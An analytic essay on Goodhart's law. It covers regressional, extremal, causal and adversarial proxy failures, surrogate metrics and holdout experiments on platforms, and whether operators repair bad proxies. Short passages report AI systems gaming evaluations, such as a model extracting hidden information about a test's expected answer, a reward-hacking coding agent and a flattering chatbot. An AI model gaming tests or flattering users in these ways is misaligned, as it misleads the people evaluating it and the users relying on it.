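A chatbot variant can top a leaderboard by luck, and a web page can reach the top of Google through bought links. Both scores overstate quality, but for different reasons. Scott Garrabrant proposed in 2017 that optimization can make a proxy fail in at least four ways, and Manheim and Garrabrant later gave simple models of these four. They define a Goodhart effect as occurring when optimization causes the statistical relationship between the proxy M and the goal G to collapse.

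In their basic set-up, a "regulator" cannot observe G and keeps only the options whose M reaches some cut-off. This is selection, which leaves the options unchanged. A regulator can also intervene by changing the options or the process that produces M.

### Regressional: selecting for noise

The model for regressional Goodhart is

M = G + noise

An option can score highly because it is good or because it is lucky, and the highest scores usually involve some of both. Suppose G and the noise are independent and normally distributed, with means of zero. Then

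E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise))

With equal variances this is m/2, so a score of 3 implies an expected goal value of 1.5. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact metric can avoid this effect. But the effect is mild, because a higher score still means a higher expected goal value, and the option with the highest score is still the best choice. If both variances are 1, the top 1 percent of options by score have an average goal value of 1.9, compared with 2.7 for the top 1 percent by the goal itself.

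### Extremal: leaving the familiar range

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection leads to options unlike those in which people observed the relationship between M and G. In one form, model insufficiency, the relationship is the same everywhere but the proxy simplifies it. Suppose the quality of an essay of L hundred words is

G = L − 0.05L²

A formula that awards one point per hundred words works well for essays of 100 to 300 words, where it overstates true quality by at most 0.45 points. But true quality peaks at 1,000 words and falls to zero at 2,000, where the formula awards 20 points.

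In the other form, a change of regime, the relationship between the metric and the goal changes beyond some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant model this as G = M + x up to the boundary and G = M + y above it. Suppose students write essays of up to 500 words themselves but fill longer ones with memorised passages. No number of short essays would reveal this switch, although a large and precise sample of them could reveal the curve in the first example.

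### Causal: changing what the proxy depends on

Manheim and Garrabrant describe three interventions that can cause the relationship between a metric M and a goal G to collapse. One changes a cause that M and G share. Suppose a library branch's opening hours X affect both loans (M) and reading (G), so that M = X + e₁ and G = X + e₂, where X and the two errors are independent and have equal variances. Across branches, the correlation between loans and reading is 0.5. If the council gives every branch the longest hours, loans and reading both rise, but the correlation falls to zero because only the errors still vary. The council can then no longer use loans to find the branches where people read least.

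The regulator can also intervene on an intermediary, a variable on the path from G to M. If reading leads people to visit the library and visits lead to loans, free coffee may bring in visitors who borrow books they never read. In metric manipulation, the regulator changes M directly, as when a teacher rewrites grades.

Selection alone can't cause any of these problems. A council that only compares branches by their loans doesn't change their hours, visitors or records.

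### Adversarial: other people's goals

Adversarial Goodhart involves an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's. In adversarial misalignment, the agent already has its own goal and exploits the way it expects the regulator to select. The regulator's proxy is G + X, where G is the true goal and X is error, and the agent promotes options in which a large X coincides with what the agent wants. When the regulator picks options with high scores, it tends to pick ones with a large X, including those the agent wants. For example, a spammer buys links to the pages that earn him commission.

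In a cobra effect, the regulator gives agents a motive to game the metric, M, by rewarding it. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Breeding is a new cause of M that the officials had not considered, which Manheim and Garrabrant call the normal form. Wells Fargo's fake accounts are another example. In the non-causal form, agents only select among options. For example, a school paid by its average test score might turn away weak applicants.

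### Why the tails of the errors matter

How long selection on a noisy score keeps helping depends on the error's tail, or how quickly extreme errors become rare. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) model the score M as the goal G plus an error, and most of their results assume that the error is independent of the goal.

An invented example shows why the tail matters. Of 10,000 answers, 1,000 are good and worth 5 points each, and the rest are worth nothing. Each answer's score equals its true value, except that a glitch adds between 20 and several thousand points to the scores of 10 answers, one of which is good.

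| Answers kept | Number | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 0.50 |
| Score of 5 or more | 1,009 | 4.96 |
| Score of 20 or more | 10 | 0.50 |

Moderate selection finds the good answers. Extreme selection finds the glitches, and the result is no better than choosing at random.

Heavy-tailed errors behave like the glitches because the largest error grows quickly as the number of options rises. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) derives the rate for Pareto distributions, in which the chance of exceeding x falls as x^(−α). The largest of K draws typically grows in proportion to K^(1/α). With α = 3, going from 1,000 draws to a million multiplies the largest draw by ten. For a normal distribution, the same increase raises the largest draw only from about 3.2 to 4.9 standard deviations.

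El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that when both the goal and the error are normally distributed, tighter selection keeps raising the average goal, although the correlation between M and G among the remaining options falls very slowly towards zero. When the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the errors are exponential, the average goal rises and then levels off. With heavier-tailed power-law errors, it rises and then drops back to the average of the unselected options. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a more general version of that last result for independent errors with much heavier tails than the goal. They also prove that if independent errors have tails slightly lighter than exponential and the goal is unbounded above, selection can raise the expected goal without limit.

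A proxy that correlates highly with the goal can still do harm when selection is strong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that, for a correlation ρ, keeping less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options can be counterproductive. That threshold is about 48 percent for a correlation of 0.9 and 14 percent for 0.99. By this formula, selecting the top 1 percent safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. The formula is better read as a warning about heavy-tailed errors than as a general rule. In one of their own examples, where goal and error both follow power laws, the harm appears only at about the top one option in four million.

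They also simulate a recommender whose designers underestimate how much past recommendations shape a user's taste. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the designers' measure correlates at 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. The highest true satisfaction score is 56,539, but the setting that ranks first on the designers' measure has a true satisfaction score of 986. The simulation is deliberately simple and isn't evidence about any real platform, but it shows how a feedback loop can produce the kind of large, rare error that the theorems describe.

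### When errors depend on the goal

In practice, a proxy's errors are probably not independent of the goal. A flattering answer can be worse than a candid one, and raters can overrate it because of the flattery. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption of independence and defines four outcomes.

| Form | As selection tightens | Example |
|---|---|---|
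| None | M stays correlated with G, and G approaches its maximum | Goal with a heavier tail than the error |
| Benign | The correlation fades, but G still approaches its maximum | Normal goal and a less variable normal error |
| Weak | The average of G stays below some ceiling short of its maximum | Bounded goal, exponential error |
| Strong | G sinks to its minimum | Heavy-tailed errors that are largest where G is smallest |

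The two papers define "weak" and "strong" differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call an outcome strong when the correlation between the proxy and the goal turns negative. Their power-law example, in which the goal returns to its starting average, would count only as weak under the later paper's definitions.

For a normal goal with variance a, a normal error with variance b and a covariance of c between them, a high score m implies an expected goal of about

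m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this gives the earlier m/2. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, which keeps the result positive. Without that assumption, light tails do not guarantee safety. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, a score of 4 implies an expected goal of −1, because the highest scores go mostly to bad options with large errors.

Something similar happens when a reward model picks the best of n answers to a maths or coding problem. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, suppose that right and wrong answers both have normally distributed scores, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, sampling more answers helps at first and then hurts. The best wrong answer catches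 up with the best right one at roughly

n = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

If the means differ by 1.5 and the standard deviations by 0.5, that is about 90 answers. Real reward models often showed this pattern in their data. Kwa and colleagues had found that one reward model's scores looked roughly normal on 16,000 texts written by a chatbot, which they took as a sign of light-tailed errors. The later result makes that less reassuring, because the theorem that light tails are safe requires the errors to be independent, which Kwa and colleagues doubted.

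### Which mechanism fits which case

The readings below are judgements, and several cases involve more than one mechanism.

| Case | Best reading | Rival reading | Evidence that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-care cost | Wrong label from the start | Regressional, with access to care as part of the noise | Whether cost overstates need more among selected patients as the cut-off rises |
| Patrols and crime records | Causal: patrols affect how much crime enters the records | Records were already skewed | Victim surveys before and after patrols move |
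| COMPAS | Wrong label from the start | Causal, if scores change whom police arrest | Arrests per offence before and after courts adopted scores |
| Robodebt | Poor evidence treated as proof, not Goodhart | Savings target corrupted officials' decisions | Whether officials chose averaging to reach the forecast |
| YouTube views | Adversarial: uploaders used misleading thumbnails | Extremal: the ranker promoted existing ones | How common such thumbnails were before the 2011 ranker |
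| Engagement feeds | Wrong from the start: impulse also drives clicks | Extremal | Whether users' ratings fall only at the highest predicted engagement |
| Essay scores | Adversarial: writers exploit a formula that is too simple | Extremal without gaming | Errors on long essays by students who know nothing of the software |
| Search spam | Adversarial misalignment | The search company's own interest in advertising | Which ranking changes the company rejected, and why |
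| Zillow | Market forecast error, made worse by owners' choices | Offers raised to gain volume | Estimates, offers and later sale prices, including for refused offers |
| Reward models | Extremal, on top of raters' biases | Wrong label alone | Raters' errors on ordinary and on heavily optimized answers |
| Leaderboard variants | Regressional: the best of many noisy scores | Adversarial: tuning to voters' taste | Whether the lead survives new votes and other tests |

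Health-care cost is a poor fit for Goodhart's law, though it looks like a textbook case. Suppose patients need either $4,000 or $8,000 of care, and that good access to doctors adds $1,000 to a patient's cost while poor access subtracts $1,000. The four possible costs are $3,000, $5,000, $7,000 and $9,000. A cut-off of $7,000 selects everyone with high need. A cut-off of $9,000 selects only those with high need and good access, and excludes equally ill patients with poor access. Tighter selection therefore does some harm. This is regressional Goodhart made worse by what Manheim and Garrabrant call an "ignored additional cause". They count it as a non-causal effect because the mistake lies in the regulator's understanding of what determines the metric, not in an intervention.

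But the $2,000 difference between equally ill patients exists before anyone sets a cut-off, and the real gap in cost between equally ill Black and White patients existed whether or not anyone ranked them. Optimization did not cause that gap, so most of the fault falls outside Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of a Goodhart effect.

Robodebt fits the definition even less well. Nobody tried to maximize averaged income, and claimants did not change their earnings to influence it. An annual average was no better or worse a guide to fortnightly pay in 2016 than it had been ten years earlier. Extremal Goodhart doesn't fit either, because it arises from pursuing ever higher values of the proxy. The department did apply averaging to many more people than it had investigated before, but it did so by moving from the most suspicious files to less suspicious ones. The savings forecast is a better candidate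 for the proxy. It stood in for the money people really owed, and officials who needed to reach it had a reason not to examine averaging closely. The cabinet proposal's false statement about how the department would assess income is consistent with that, but doesn't show what motivated it.

Zillow's case combines noise in its price estimates with selection by informed homeowners. The winner's curse makes a company overpay when its estimate is the higher of two. This is regressional Goodhart because it doesn't depend on what the owner knows. Adverse selection by well-informed owners resembles adversarial misalignment, but in Manheim and Garrabrant's model the agent acts before the regulator selects, whereas the owners chose after Zillow made its offer. The sudden swing from profit to loss suggests a third fault. This could be a regime change, if the market began to behave differently after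 the forecasting model had learned from it.

### Objections to the taxonomy

The regressional category may be too broad to count as Goodhart's law. Every imperfect measure contains noise, and selecting on a measure doesn't make it any worse. In the equal-variance example, a score of 3 implies an expected goal value of 1.5 both before and after anyone uses the score. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* explains the law as people changing their behaviour in response to a measure, which would exclude noise.

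Manheim and Garrabrant can rightly reply that the relationship weakens among the selected options. In the same example, the correlation between M and G is 0.71 overall but only 0.30 within the top 1 percent by score. However, any correlation weakens when the range of scores narrows, and this does not mean that selection has stopped working. It seems better to keep the category as a baseline, because people who forget about noise will be disappointed even by a proxy with no other flaw. "Collapse" is then reserved for cases where further selection gains nothing or does harm.

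The "adversarial" category overlaps with the other three because it describes who makes a relationship fail, while they describe how it fails. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge this overlap when they class the normal cobra effect as a form of causal Goodhart. At the library's North branch, staff manipulated the metric, which is causal, and did so because the council had tied budgets to loans, which is adversarial. Describing the statistical failure separately from who is responsible would be clearer. It would also help with GPT-5.6 Sol, which extracted hidden information about the expected answer to a test. That broke the link between passing and ability, whether or not the model had goals of its own.

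Later papers use the labels loosely. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) describes an agent's response to a scoring rule as causal Goodhart, though an agent responding to a regulator's incentive also fits what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) defines regressional Goodhart as a correlation that degrades under optimization pressure. Its example is a coding agent that is told to make a program fast and, at the extreme, produces code that nobody can maintain. Manheim and Garrabrant would probably call that extremal. Because researchers can use the same label for different things, a count of "extremal" or "causal" cases across papers would not be very informative.

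### Measurement validity as an alternative

Several of the hard cases are easier to describe as failures of construct validity. On this view, the first question about health-care cost is whether it ever measured need, and the question of optimization comes second. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* gives an example of a proxy that falls short before anyone games it. Journal editors want to know whether a study will replicate, but they must decide whether to publish it before anyone can find out.

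Both frameworks apply when using a valid measure makes it less valid. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) holds that a benchmark is valid only as long as scores on it correlate with the ability it was built to detect, and that the correlation weakens once developers optimize for the benchmark. Correlation isn't enough to make a measure valid, as the example of children's shoe sizes showed. But the paper is right that a measure can lose its validity, so a validation study done before release can go out of date.

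The proxies in COMPAS and Robodebt could mislead without anyone trying to influence them, so poor validity explains those cases better than Goodhart's law does. Goodhart's law is the better explanation for search spam and padded essays, because links and length were useful signals until people learned to produce them with little effort. Comparing the metric M with the goal G before and after a system comes into use would help distinguish the two explanations, though other changes over the same period could also explain an error that appears afterwards.

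### What each diagnosis implies for repair

If the label was wrong from the start, the remedy is a better label. Optimizing less does not help much, because a hospital that ranks patients only loosely by cost still puts people with good access to doctors ahead of equally ill people with poor access.

The remedy for ordinary noise is to measure more precisely or to shrink each score towards the average, with noisier scores shrunk more. Suppose the true values of two options come from a distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. One option scores 3 with a noise variance of 1, and the other scores 2 with a noise variance of 0.25. Their expected values are 1.5 and 1.6, so the option with the lower score is the better choice. If all scores are equally noisy, shrinking them makes the estimates more accurate but doesn't change the ranking.

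To limit extremal failures, a developer can stop optimizing earlier, collect data on extreme cases, or choose at random from the top tenth of a trusted set of options instead of always taking the highest score. If the average size of the error across the whole set is at most 0.2 points, the average overestimate in the top tenth can't exceed 2 points, however the errors are distributed. Yano and colleagues propose a rule that stops sampling answers when their formula predicts that more sampling will do harm. With a reward model prone to this failure, the rule improved accuracy on the questions where further sampling had been making results worse. The rule depends on the higher-scoring group of answers being the correct one, so it can fail when the reward model gives wrong answers higher scores on average. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) instead adjusts how strongly to favor high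 scores for each prompt, based on how the scores are spread near the top.

When a system's own actions distort the proxy, gathering more of the same data can entrench the error, as when a patrol keeps returning to the district with the most recorded crime. Police could send some patrols to random places, or use victim surveys that don't depend on where officers go. When people game the proxy, a designer has to make gaming harder, reduce the reward for it, or check the results independently. A more accurate essay-scoring formula would not be enough by itself, because students and coaching schools would still have a reason to look for its weaknesses.

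## Surrogate metrics, guardrail metrics and long-term holdouts

Companies that run websites and apps can check a proxy more directly than a police department can, because they can change the product for some users and not for others. In a randomized test, or A/B test, software randomly assigns each user to the current version or a new one. This makes the two groups alike on average, so if they later behave differently by more than luck would explain, the new version is the cause. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), based on a workshop with 26 experts from platforms and universities, reports that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 such tests a year, and some run more than 100,000. Most tests last two weeks or less, but the companies care about results over a quarter or a year.

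### Why two weeks may be too short

On social media, a change in ranking affects the number of daily users with a half-life of about a month, meaning that the effect takes a month to reach half its final size. If it approaches that size at a steady rate, the share it has reached after *t* days is

1 − 2^(−t/30)

After 14 days this is 28 percent. A change that will eventually reduce a platform's daily users by 1 percent has by then reduced them by only 0.28 percent, and a test may be too small to detect that. Facebook once gave users a partly chronological feed and found that they spent 3 percent less time on the site after 10 days, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Time spent was still falling when the experiment ended. The fall was much larger in the 2020 election study, which lasted three months.

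Effects can also fade or change direction. A Pinterest feature that drew users' attention with badges raised the number of daily users by 7 percent at first but only 2.5 percent in the long run. Three weeks after YouTube demoted tabloid-type videos, watch time was down 0.5 percent, but it later increased, which a three-week test would have missed.

The workshop's participants considered such reversals rare, and Microsoft could not find any statistically significant ones among its own experiments. But Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. Teams usually stop a test early if the result is very good or very bad, so the tests that run for months are not a representative sample. The known reversals also cluster in a few kinds of change, including changes to content quality and aggressive attempts to raise revenue in games. One would expect a short-term proxy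 to diverge from the goal for these changes, so a low overall rate of reversals is only weak evidence that reversals are rare among them.

### Predicting the slow outcome from quick ones

A surrogate metric is an outcome that can be measured quickly and is used to estimate an effect on one that is slow or costly to measure. The simplest surrogate is an early measurement of the same outcome, such as visits in the first week instead of visits after six months. Sigerson and colleagues report that this is often hard to improve on. Early measurements work badly for rare events such as travel bookings, where a company needs other signs of what a customer intends to do.

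Let A be the version a person receives, S the short-term outcome and Y the long-term one. In 1989 Prentice proposed a condition under which S can stand in for Y:

P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S)

Once we know S, learning which version the person had tells us nothing more about Y. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that this rules out any effect of the version on the long-term outcome that bypasses S, and any unrecorded factor that influences both S and Y. Free time is one such factor. People with more of it watch more this week and are more likely to be watching next year, but a feature that gets busy people to watch more doesn't give them any free time.

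A well-known case from medicine shows that improving a surrogate can make the real outcome worse. Patients who have frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress those beats, reasonably expecting them to save lives. A randomized trial then found that patients taking the drugs died more often than patients taking a placebo.

Invented figures show how both facts can be true. Suppose half of untreated patients have frequent irregular beats and a 10 percent risk of death, and the other half have a 4 percent risk, for an average of 7 percent. A drug cuts the share with frequent irregular beats to one in ten. If risk depended only on those beats, the average would fall to 4.6 percent. But if the drug also adds 5 percentage points to every patient's risk through some other effect, the average rises to 9.6 percent. The correlation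 between irregular beats and death among untreated patients is real, but no amount of data on those patients would reveal the risk the drug adds.

One response is to measure several short-term outcomes, in the hope that together they capture more of the routes to the long-term one. Athey and colleagues combine them in a surrogate index. An analyst first uses historical data to estimate

μ(s) = E[Y | S = s]

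μ is the average long-term outcome for people with a given set of short-term results. In practice, the estimate also uses characteristics recorded before the test. The analyst then computes μ for everyone in a new test and subtracts the control group's average from the test group's.

A hypothetical subscription video service wants to know how a new home page will affect the share of customers who stay for a year. It records whether each new customer watches on most days in the first two weeks and whether they finish a series.

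| First two weeks | Past customers who stayed a year | Share of control group | Share of test group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few days, no finished series | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| Few days, finished a series | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| Most days, no finished series | 50% | 20% | 45% |
| Most days, finished a series | 80% | 20% | 15% |

The index for the control group is 0.4 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.2 × 80 = 54 percent. For the test group it is 52.5 percent, so the new home page should lower retention by 1.5 percentage points. But the share of customers watching on most days rose from 40 to 60 percent. If past customers had the same mix as the control group, an index based only on days watched would have predicted that retention would rise to 57.7 percent.

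*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method. Assignment in the new test must be random or equivalent to random, Prentice's condition must hold for the combined short-term outcomes, and the relationship between short-term and long-term outcomes must be the same in the new test as in the historical data. The company controls only the first. If the new home page also hides the cancel button, more customers will stay than the index predicts, because hiding the button affects retention without passing through either measure.

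### How well surrogates have done

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) compared surrogate predictions with two-month results in 200 Netflix tests and reports that the two agreed about 95 percent of the time. That figure overstates how useful the index is. If Netflix used the index to launch only changes with a statistically significant benefit, it would launch 65 percent of those that the two-month results supported, and 79 percent of its launches would be right. For every 100 changes worth launching, it would miss 35 and launch about 17 others that the two-month results did not support. If the 95 percent measures agreement on whether to launch, as Sigerson and colleagues describe it, then only about one change in ten was worth launching, and a rule that rejected everything would have agreed with the two-month results about 90 percent of the time. The two-month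 results cover far less than a year, and they contain chance error too, so some of the index's apparent mistakes may not be mistakes.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) provides some evidence over a longer period. Researchers used a surrogate index to estimate an effect on revenue, then waited for the actual 18-month figures. After the first month of data, they could not distinguish the index's estimates from those based on the real outcome. By contrast, choosing whom to target by revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice.

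Results were worse at the music service Pandora, which varied the number of advertisements that listeners heard in a 21-month experiment. When researchers tried to recover the long-term effects from observational data, several methods gave biased answers, and some got the direction wrong. Sigerson and colleagues therefore prefer to learn the relationship between short-term and long-term effects from past experiments, but this can also mislead. If a test group happens to contain more heavy users, its usage will look high after both 7 and 60 days. Across many tests, the measured short-term and long-term effects will then be correlated even if none of the changes did anything. One remedy is to split each test's users at random into two halves, measure the short-term effect in one half and the long-term effect in the other, and check whether the correlation remains.

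### Guardrail metrics

During one test, a bug in Microsoft's Bing search engine made the search results worse. People had to search again to find what they wanted and clicked on more advertisements, so searches and revenue both rose. A team that judged the test by those two metrics would have kept the bug.

The number of searches equals visits multiplied by searches per visit, and these two factors can move in opposite directions. Someone who visits 10 times a month and searches twice per visit makes 20 searches. If poor results push her to 2.4 searches per visit, the total rises to 24. If she later takes two of her ten visits to another search engine, it falls to 19.2. Visits per user would therefore be a sensible guardrail metric, a measure that a change must not worsen beyond a set margin, even if it improves the main metric.

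Teams often check a guardrail by asking whether a test found significant harm. Small tests usually pass this check because they rarely find anything significant. A non-inferiority test instead requires evidence that any harm is acceptably small. Let Δ be the true change in the guardrail and *m* the largest loss the company will accept. The test starts from the assumption that Δ ≤ −*m*, and the product change passes only if the data rule this out. In practice, the whole confidence interval for Δ must lie above −*m*. The table uses invented results and sets *m* at 0.5 percent of visits.

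| Estimated change in visits | 95% confidence interval | Significant harm? | Passes the non-inferiority test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3% | −1.3% to +0.7% | No | No |
| −0.3% | −0.4% to −0.2% | Yes | Yes |
| −0.1% | −0.3% to +0.1% | No | Yes |

The first change passes the ordinary check only because the test was too small to give a precise estimate. The second reduces visits, but by less than the company has decided it can accept. Its test needed about 100 times as many users as the first because its interval is a tenth as wide. For the same reason, halving the margin requires roughly four times as many users.

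Statistical methods don't determine how large the margin should be, and small permitted losses add up. If a company launches 20 changes that each reduce visits by 0.3 percent, every one can pass, but together they reduce visits by 5.8 percent. A guardrail metric that responds slowly can also show no change during a short test. In a later experiment, Bing deliberately made its search results worse. Users first put more effort into rewording their searches and only gradually came back less often. A two-week test might have missed most of the drop in visits.

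### Holding a group back for months

A long-term holdout is a randomly chosen group of users from whom a company withholds a change for months or years, so that it can compare them with users who get the change. YouTube's practice of holding back survey answers is different because it tests a model's predictions rather than the effect of using them. Some holdouts cover many changes at once. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* describes a group of Facebook users from whom the company withheld every change it was testing, in order to measure the changes' combined effect. The paper used this group to study advertising over nine years. A group like this could reveal the 5.8 percent loss that 20 separate tests had let through.

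Google used long experiments to find out whether people learn to ignore advertisements. More advertisements per page bring more clicks at first. In a hypothetical example where each advertisement has a 5 percent chance of a click, going from two advertisements to three raises clicks per search from 0.10 to 0.15. If users then tire of poor advertisements and the chance falls to 3 percent, clicks drop to 0.09, less than before the change.

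This learning is hard to measure because it is small compared with the immediate effect, which varies with the season and other updates. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two solutions. In one, Google identified browsers by cookies, small files that a website stores on a device, and kept each browser in the same group, usually for about three months. It then showed both groups the same advertisements. Any remaining difference in how readily they clicked had to come from what they had seen earlier.

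That gives an answer only at the end, so Google also tracked the learning as it happened. Each day it gave the new version to a fresh random set of browsers, for that day only. Their users saw the same version as the long-term test group but had not had time to get used to it, so comparing the two groups isolated the effect of experience. Across 10 changes to the number and ranking of advertisements, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new steady level.

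*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) attributes users' learning to the quality of the advertisements they had already seen or clicked on. Google built a model that predicts the long-term effect from short-term measures of quality, and cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business, though they give no revenue figures. They also say they had "extremely small data", because each three-month study gave the model only one data point, and they found the effects of changes to the page's design much harder to predict.

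Facebook ran a similar experiment on notifications for more than a year. It sent one group only the notifications it judged relevant and compared them with users who received the usual number. Time spent fell at first, so a two-week test would have rejected the change, but Sigerson and colleagues report that after a year the group with fewer notifications was spending more time on Facebook than the others. Users may learn to ignore frequent notifications as they learn to ignore poor advertisements, but the result doesn't show why their time on Facebook rose.

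### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

Holdouts can also reveal unintended effects. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms asked 28 celebrities to record clips telling viewers it was late and they should go to bed. For about a week, its recommender gave these clips a small boost between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10 percent of users. The boost stopped once a user had been shown one clip. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

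The platform showed a reminder to about 18 percent of the treated group and 2 percent of the control group. But the treated group's late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and their total use by 2.18 percent. Eight weeks after the campaign, their late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher. Users who never opened the app at night showed no effect, as expected if the clips caused the increase.

Luo and colleagues argue that the campaign retrained the recommender. Before the campaign, the system had shown some people little celebrity material, so it had no data showing that they liked it. The reminders produced new data, and the system then recommended more entertainment. After the boost ended, the treated group's feeds contained a larger share of games, anime and sports and a smaller share of books and news.

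The experiment is strong evidence that the campaign backfired, but the evidence for this explanation is less direct. Feeds would also have shifted if the clips had changed people's habits and the recommender had adapted to them. The share of celebrity entertainment grew by only 0.6 percent in the following eight weeks, while the share of games grew by 3.9 percent, which is odd if the recommender had mainly learned that people liked celebrities. The effect is also surprisingly large. If the reminders caused all of it, a single clip of under 30 seconds nearly doubled late-night use among the people who saw one because of the boost.

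Late-night use was already up in the first week, so it was clear early that the campaign was failing. A guardrail on late-night use would have been enough to stop it. The longer comparison was needed to discover that stopping the campaign would not immediately undo the effect.

### What long tests still miss

The long-term outcome in these experiments is usually retention or time spent, which is itself a proxy. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, modelled the choices of two million American Netflix users. They estimate that returning to the type of recommender Netflix used ten years earlier would reduce engagement by 4 percent, and recommending whatever is most popular would reduce it by 12 percent. Several of them work for Netflix and have a financial stake in it. The researchers treat engagement and variety of viewing as strong proxies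 for retention, and decline to make precise claims about what the recommendations are worth to users. Retention is probably a better guide for a paid service than for a free one, since subscribers have to keep paying, but some people keep paying because they forget to cancel.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) proposes a more demanding outcome, "long-term user value", based on people's considered preferences. It calls on platforms to run holdouts of at least 12 months, publish the results and have them audited. Publication would let outsiders see which outcomes a company measures, but it would not by itself make the company measure the right ones. Someone would still have to survey users, with all the problems that surveys have.

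Holdouts also compare only the users in the test. If a recommender makes a video mocking a schoolgirl popular, the harm to her doesn't appear in either group's viewing figures, and she may not use the site at all. Cunningham and colleagues point out that platforms' long tests of chronological feeds measured effects on viewers but not on the people who make the posts. People in a holdout group also read posts by publishers who have already adapted to the change, as happened in Facebook's test of its MSI ranking. A short test can easily miss people who seldom visit, because it may end before they next log in.

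A surrogate can stop working once a team has to raise it. One workshop participant gave the example of a company whose past tests show that people active after 7 days tend to be active after 60. A team could then send everyone a notification every 7 days, which would raise activity on day 7 for a reason that has little to do with whether people want to come back. Sigerson and colleagues warn that a surrogate learned from notification tests may mislead when a team applies it to ranking, and that it can go out of date even for notifications as they change. A company therefore has to keep running some long experiments after it has found a surrogate it trusts, including on changes that look safe according to the surrogate.

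## Does the repair of bad proxies show that the risk is manageable?

YouTube gave up ranking by views, Facebook stopped rewarding angry faces, and OpenAI withdrew a flattering chatbot within days. An optimist could argue from this record as follows:

1. Operators notice when a proxy diverges from the goal.
2. They replace it with a better one.
3. The harm in the meantime is bounded and reversible.
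4. The same conditions will hold for more capable systems.
5. So the risk is manageable.

Past cases are good evidence about how people notice and repair bad proxies and how much harm the proxies do, but much weaker evidence about more capable systems, where the dispute is based on theory and forecasts.

### Who noticed, and how long repair took

The times in this table are approximate, because operators seldom announce when they first knew of a fault.

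| Case | Who found the fault | Time until the operator acted | Who bore most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | OpenAI | Days | Users |
| Zillow Offers | Zillow | Months after the overpriced purchases | Shareholders and staff |
| YouTube views | YouTube's engineers | About a year | Viewers |
| Facebook reactions | Facebook's staff | About three years | Users |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | The city, in a pilot | Before full use | Applicants in the pilot |
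| Michigan's MiDAS | Claimants and outside reviewers | Nearly two years, and longer to review old cases | Claimants |
| Robodebt | Government lawyers, tribunal members, then a court case | More than four years | Benefit recipients, later taxpayers |
| Health-care cost | Outside researchers | At least four years, and unclear since | Patients, especially Black patients |

In several of the slow cases, people inside the organisation knew early. Government lawyers doubted income averaging before Robodebt began, and a Facebook employee warned that favouring controversial posts could bring in more abuse. Noticing a problem is often easier than fixing it, because the person who notices also needs the power to change the system, or a court that will force the change.

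Repair tends to be quicker when the divergence hurts the operator. Zillow had to resell its homes, so its mistakes showed up in its accounts within months. A hospital whose score overlooks a sick patient sees no loss, and the patient probably never learns that the score existed.

Who loses money does not explain every case. Amsterdam dropped its model although wrong flags would have harmed applicants, not the city. Facebook took years to set the angry reaction's weight to zero, although the reaction was apparently earning it nothing by then. OpenAI acted within days, although users in its trial had seemed to like the flattering version. Robodebt ended up costing the government more than it brought in, but those costs came long after the government had budgeted for the forecast savings. How soon evidence about the goal reaches someone with authority may matter as much as who loses money. Eight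 cases are too few to separate the two effects.

The eight cases in the table are also only ones that somebody found. Bad proxies that nobody has examined are missing, so the table makes detection look more reliable than it is. The researchers who exposed the flaw in the health-care label had access that outsiders rarely get.

The claim that operators find a better proxy is even weaker. YouTube and Facebook found one, at least by their own measures. But Zillow closed its home-buying business, Amsterdam abandoned its model, Michigan returned fraud decisions to staff, and OpenAI went back to an older version. OpenAI's replacement for one flawed coding benchmark was also flawed. Operators have often responded by doing without the software, which is possible only while people still have another way to do the work.

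### Harm that repair does not undo

Zillow lost $880 million, but the harm was limited because a company can't lose more than its investors and lenders put in. Most of them had also chosen to take that risk.

The people who received false debts had not chosen to be assessed by the system. Australia could refund their money, but it can't reverse the deaths for which the settlement also allows claims. If a judge detains a defendant because of a misleading re-arrest score, the defendant can't get back the weeks spent in detention. A patient who misses a place in a care programme may suffer kidney damage that fixing the software later won't heal.

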